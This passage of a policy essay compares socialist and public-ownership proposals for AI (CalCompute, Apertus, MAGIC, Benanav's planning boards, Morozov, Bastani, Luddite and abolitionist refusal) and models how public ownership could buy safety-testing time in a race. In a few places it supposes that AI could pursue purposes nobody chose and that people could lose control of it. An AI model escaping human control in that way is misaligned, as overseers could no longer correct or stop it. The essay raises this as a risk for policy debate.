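Publicly run computing could reduce risk more directly. If a utility owned every large data centre, it could see what its customers were training and refuse to run a job that had no safety approval. But most plans for public computing are meant to give more people access. California's SB 53, for example, provides for a public cloud called CalCompute for researchers and start-ups. Cheap computing on a large scale would weaken the big companies' control of the industry, but it could also lead more developers to compete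 with them.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier's own model is the "AI Public Option", a publicly built system that private ones would have to match. Their example is Apertus, which researchers at Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

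This is below the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in Sanders's bills. They concede that Apertus can't compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Apertus therefore adds little danger, but it doesn't slow the companies building more dangerous models.

### Government projects designed to control risk

Mainstream AI safety also has proposals for public AI projects, but these are meant to control risk rather than share profits. The oldest precedent is the American plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. The plan failed because the United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

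Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed something similar for AI in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves. If every country with large data centres joined, no rival would be left to race against. But the consortium would have enormous economic power, so a socialist would have even more reason to ask who received the profits and who appointed its directors.

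Other proposals would leave a rival country outside. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the American government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies. He wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead and use some of it to make the systems safe. In 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested learning from Intelsat, the consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. Dozens of countries joined even though the United States held 61 per cent of it at first, but the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competitor in 1971.

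Sanders's fund would share the surplus while companies kept racing, whereas MAGIC would end the race and let its members decide most questions about the surplus. The two could be combined, but a public monopoly that paid dividends to everyone would give its owners a reason to want faster progress, so Nolan's objection would also apply.

### Benanav's planned economy and Morozov's reply

Someone would still have to decide how much AI a society should build. The economic historian Aaron Benanav has designed an economy in which elected boards would make such decisions. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, summarises and attacks the design in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter.

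Benanav argues that capitalism is run only for profit and that Soviet-style socialism was run only for output. His "multi-criterial economy" would be run for several goals at once, such as sustainability, good work, free time and care, without reducing them to a single number. People would receive non-tradable credits for consumption. Firms would use a separate currency of points, which Investment Boards would allocate to projects. A public statistical system, the Data Matrix, would show the consequences of each choice, such as how building more homes would affect working hours.

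In Benanav's proposed economy, firms can't keep their earnings. A successful AI company today can spend its revenue on a larger model, which brings in more revenue. Under Benanav's plan, it would have to ask a board for the points every time, and the board could refuse. Of all the left's economic plans, this one does the most to stop reinvested revenue from driving the AI race, although Benanav designed it for other reasons.

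The weakness is that the boards would balance goals against each other. That makes sense for free time and housing, because a society that gets the balance wrong can correct it the next year. A board that accepted slightly more risk of extinction in return for much better health care might not be able to correct its mistake. The boards would need a fixed limit on some risks, which they could not exceed for the sake of other goals.

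Morozov objects that Benanav treats technology as a neutral tool, which capitalists misuse and better institutions could take over. He cites the historian David Noble, who studied the automation of machine tools after the Second World War. One method recorded a skilled machinist's movements and replayed them, which kept the machinist's knowledge on the shop floor. In another, engineers wrote programs in an office. Noble argued that companies chose the second method partly because it gave managers control, even though it was somewhat less efficient.

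Morozov sees similar choices in AI. Companies chose to present language models as people to chat with, run them in distant data centres, and keep their workings secret. He adds that nobody can settle the right values for AI in advance, because using AI changes what people value. A board that tried would produce what he calls "woke AI by democratic mandate". He wants many municipal and cooperative projects instead, such as a city's model trained on public documents, or models that artists and archivists build for endangered languages.

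Benanav could answer that somebody must still decide which of these projects gets the electricity. Morozov admits that his examples aren't a blueprint, and he writes little about how to allocate resources between them. But he has the stronger argument about neutrality. A socialist government that took over today's models would get systems that companies had trained to act alone because such systems sell.

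Alignment researchers agree with Morozov that a good owner is not enough. He thinks AI carries the purposes of the people who made it, but they fear it may have purposes nobody chose. His remedy is to try different arrangements and "modify or abandon them" when they fail. That works for a city's chatbot, but it assumes that people can always abandon the experiment, and alignment researchers worry that people could lose control of AI and be unable to.

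### Building it and sharing the output

Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) is the most enthusiastic socialist case for building advanced machines. Bastani, a British journalist, argues that technology is lowering the prices of information, energy and labour, possibly to near zero. He thinks solar panels, automation, gene editing, lab-grown food and asteroid mining could end scarcity. In his view, capitalism can't cope with such abundance, because companies need scarcity to make a profit and so create it with patents and monopolies. He argues that under common ownership, people would work very little and live well.

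He would start with free public services, including housing, transport and health care, and with more worker-owned firms and publicly controlled banks. The research group Epoch AI lists similar "universal basic services" as one way a government could support people after AGI.

The five crises that Bastani says make his programme urgent include climate change and unemployment caused by machines, but not loss of control over AI. His plan would therefore change who gains from AI without reducing the chance of extinction, and might raise it by adding popular demand for faster automation. It also depends on the public keeping control of the machines after most people have stopped working and can no longer strike, so democratic control would have to be secure before then.

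### Luddites, abolitionists and refusal

When Sanders presented his fund, he said, "I'm not a Luddite" (Fortune, 2026), but some on the left think he should be one. Gavin Mueller, in *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), and Brian Merchant, in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), point out that the Luddites broke the frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods with untrained workers, often left other frames alone, and didn't hate machines in general. Mueller argues that resisting new machinery helped workers organise, and that Marxists should try to slow technology down instead of waiting to inherit it.

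Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) applies this to Sanders's fund. It calls AI "a weapon of class war from above" and argues that bosses want it because it makes workers' knowledge cheaper. A public owner who collected dividends from AI would also profit from workers' loss of bargaining power. The article calls for a socialist movement against AI.

Dan McQuillan's *Resisting AI* (2022) has the most developed theory. McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London who trained as a physicist, argues that machine learning sorts people by statistical patterns without giving them reasons they could challenge. A welfare office that uses it to decide whom to investigate can take away someone's income without having to justify the decision. He thinks this suits authoritarian governments, and calls his approach anti-fascist. He wants councils of workers and local people to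 decide whether to allow such systems at all. One of his models is the Lucas Plan of 1976. Workers facing redundancy at a British aerospace company proposed making about 150 useful products, including heat pumps and kidney machines, but management rejected the plan.

Abolitionists, who take their name from the movements against slavery and prisons, argue that some systems are unacceptable whoever runs them. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition campaigned for years against software that predicted where crimes would happen. The Los Angeles police dropped the best-known of these programs in April 2020, though their chief gave the cost as the reason. Sanders's ban on superintelligence is abolitionist in form, because it prohibits the system rather than setting rules for running it better.

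The AI Now Institute's *Promote an Economic Agenda That Decenters AI* makes the milder proposal of investing in other industries that provide good jobs. Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* goes further. According to the publisher's description, the only sure way to prevent companies from replacing all human labour is to stop them.

Refusal would lower existential risk more than any form of ownership if everyone took part, because there would be no system to lose control of. However, McQuillan's councils would mostly stop employers and agencies from using AI. That would reduce the laboratories' income, but a laboratory with rich investors could still train a dangerous model.

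Popular resistance has sometimes stopped or delayed a technology. The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and hanged many of them. But in 1830 farm labourers in southern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that many farmers didn't bring them back for years. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 against opening a finished nuclear power station, and it never produced any power. Refusing nuclear power did not protect Austria from accidents abroad, however. Eight years after the vote, fallout from Chernobyl made it one of the most contaminated countries outside the Soviet Union.

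### A public laboratory in a race

If a democratic country owned its leading AI laboratory and a foreign rival were close behind, Bastani would want the laboratory to win and share the results, while McQuillan would close it. Benanav's boards could cut its funding but would have to weigh the consequences of falling behind. Morozov's small cooperatives would hardly affect the race.

Public ownership could allow more time for safety testing by ending the race between domestic laboratories. Suppose that releasing a superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each month of testing lowers that risk by one percentage point. The nearest foreign rival is 12 months behind, but another domestic company is only two months behind. A private laboratory that wants to stay ahead can test for two months, which leaves the risk at 18 per cent. A government that owned both domestic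 laboratories could test for 12 months and reduce the risk to 8 per cent. If the foreign rival were only three months behind, the government could test for only three months, leaving the risk at 17 per cent. Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe Chinese competitors as "only a few months behind", so at present public ownership alone would gain very little time.

The owner would also have to want to use that time for safety, and a democratic government may not. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 against a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead.

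Even without a profit motive, competition between states can lead a public body to compromise safety, as it did in Britain in the 1950s. A public body answerable to an elected government ran two reactors at Windscale to make material for nuclear weapons. The government wanted a hydrogen bomb before a test ban and in time to win American cooperation. To raise production, engineers cut down the metal casing around the fuel, despite safety warnings. One of the reactors caught fire in October 1957, and the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report on the accident, partly to protect his negotiations with Washington.

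Still, a public laboratory could do several things that a private one could not. It could stop developing AI for years without going bankrupt, as long as voters paid its costs. It could merge with its domestic competitors, whereas private companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law. It could also give its safety research to a foreign rival, because it would lose no sales if the rival's system became safer too.

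Most importantly, a government that owned an AI company could offer a rival government a deal to pause development and inspect each other's laboratories. A private company can't sign a treaty, and its shareholders would object to showing a competitor its secrets. But governments can open private companies to inspection without owning them, as they have under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose international inspectors have visited private chemical plants since 1997. With public ownership, the government would avoid a fight with the company's lobbyists over the treaty, but would still have to persuade its rival to sign.
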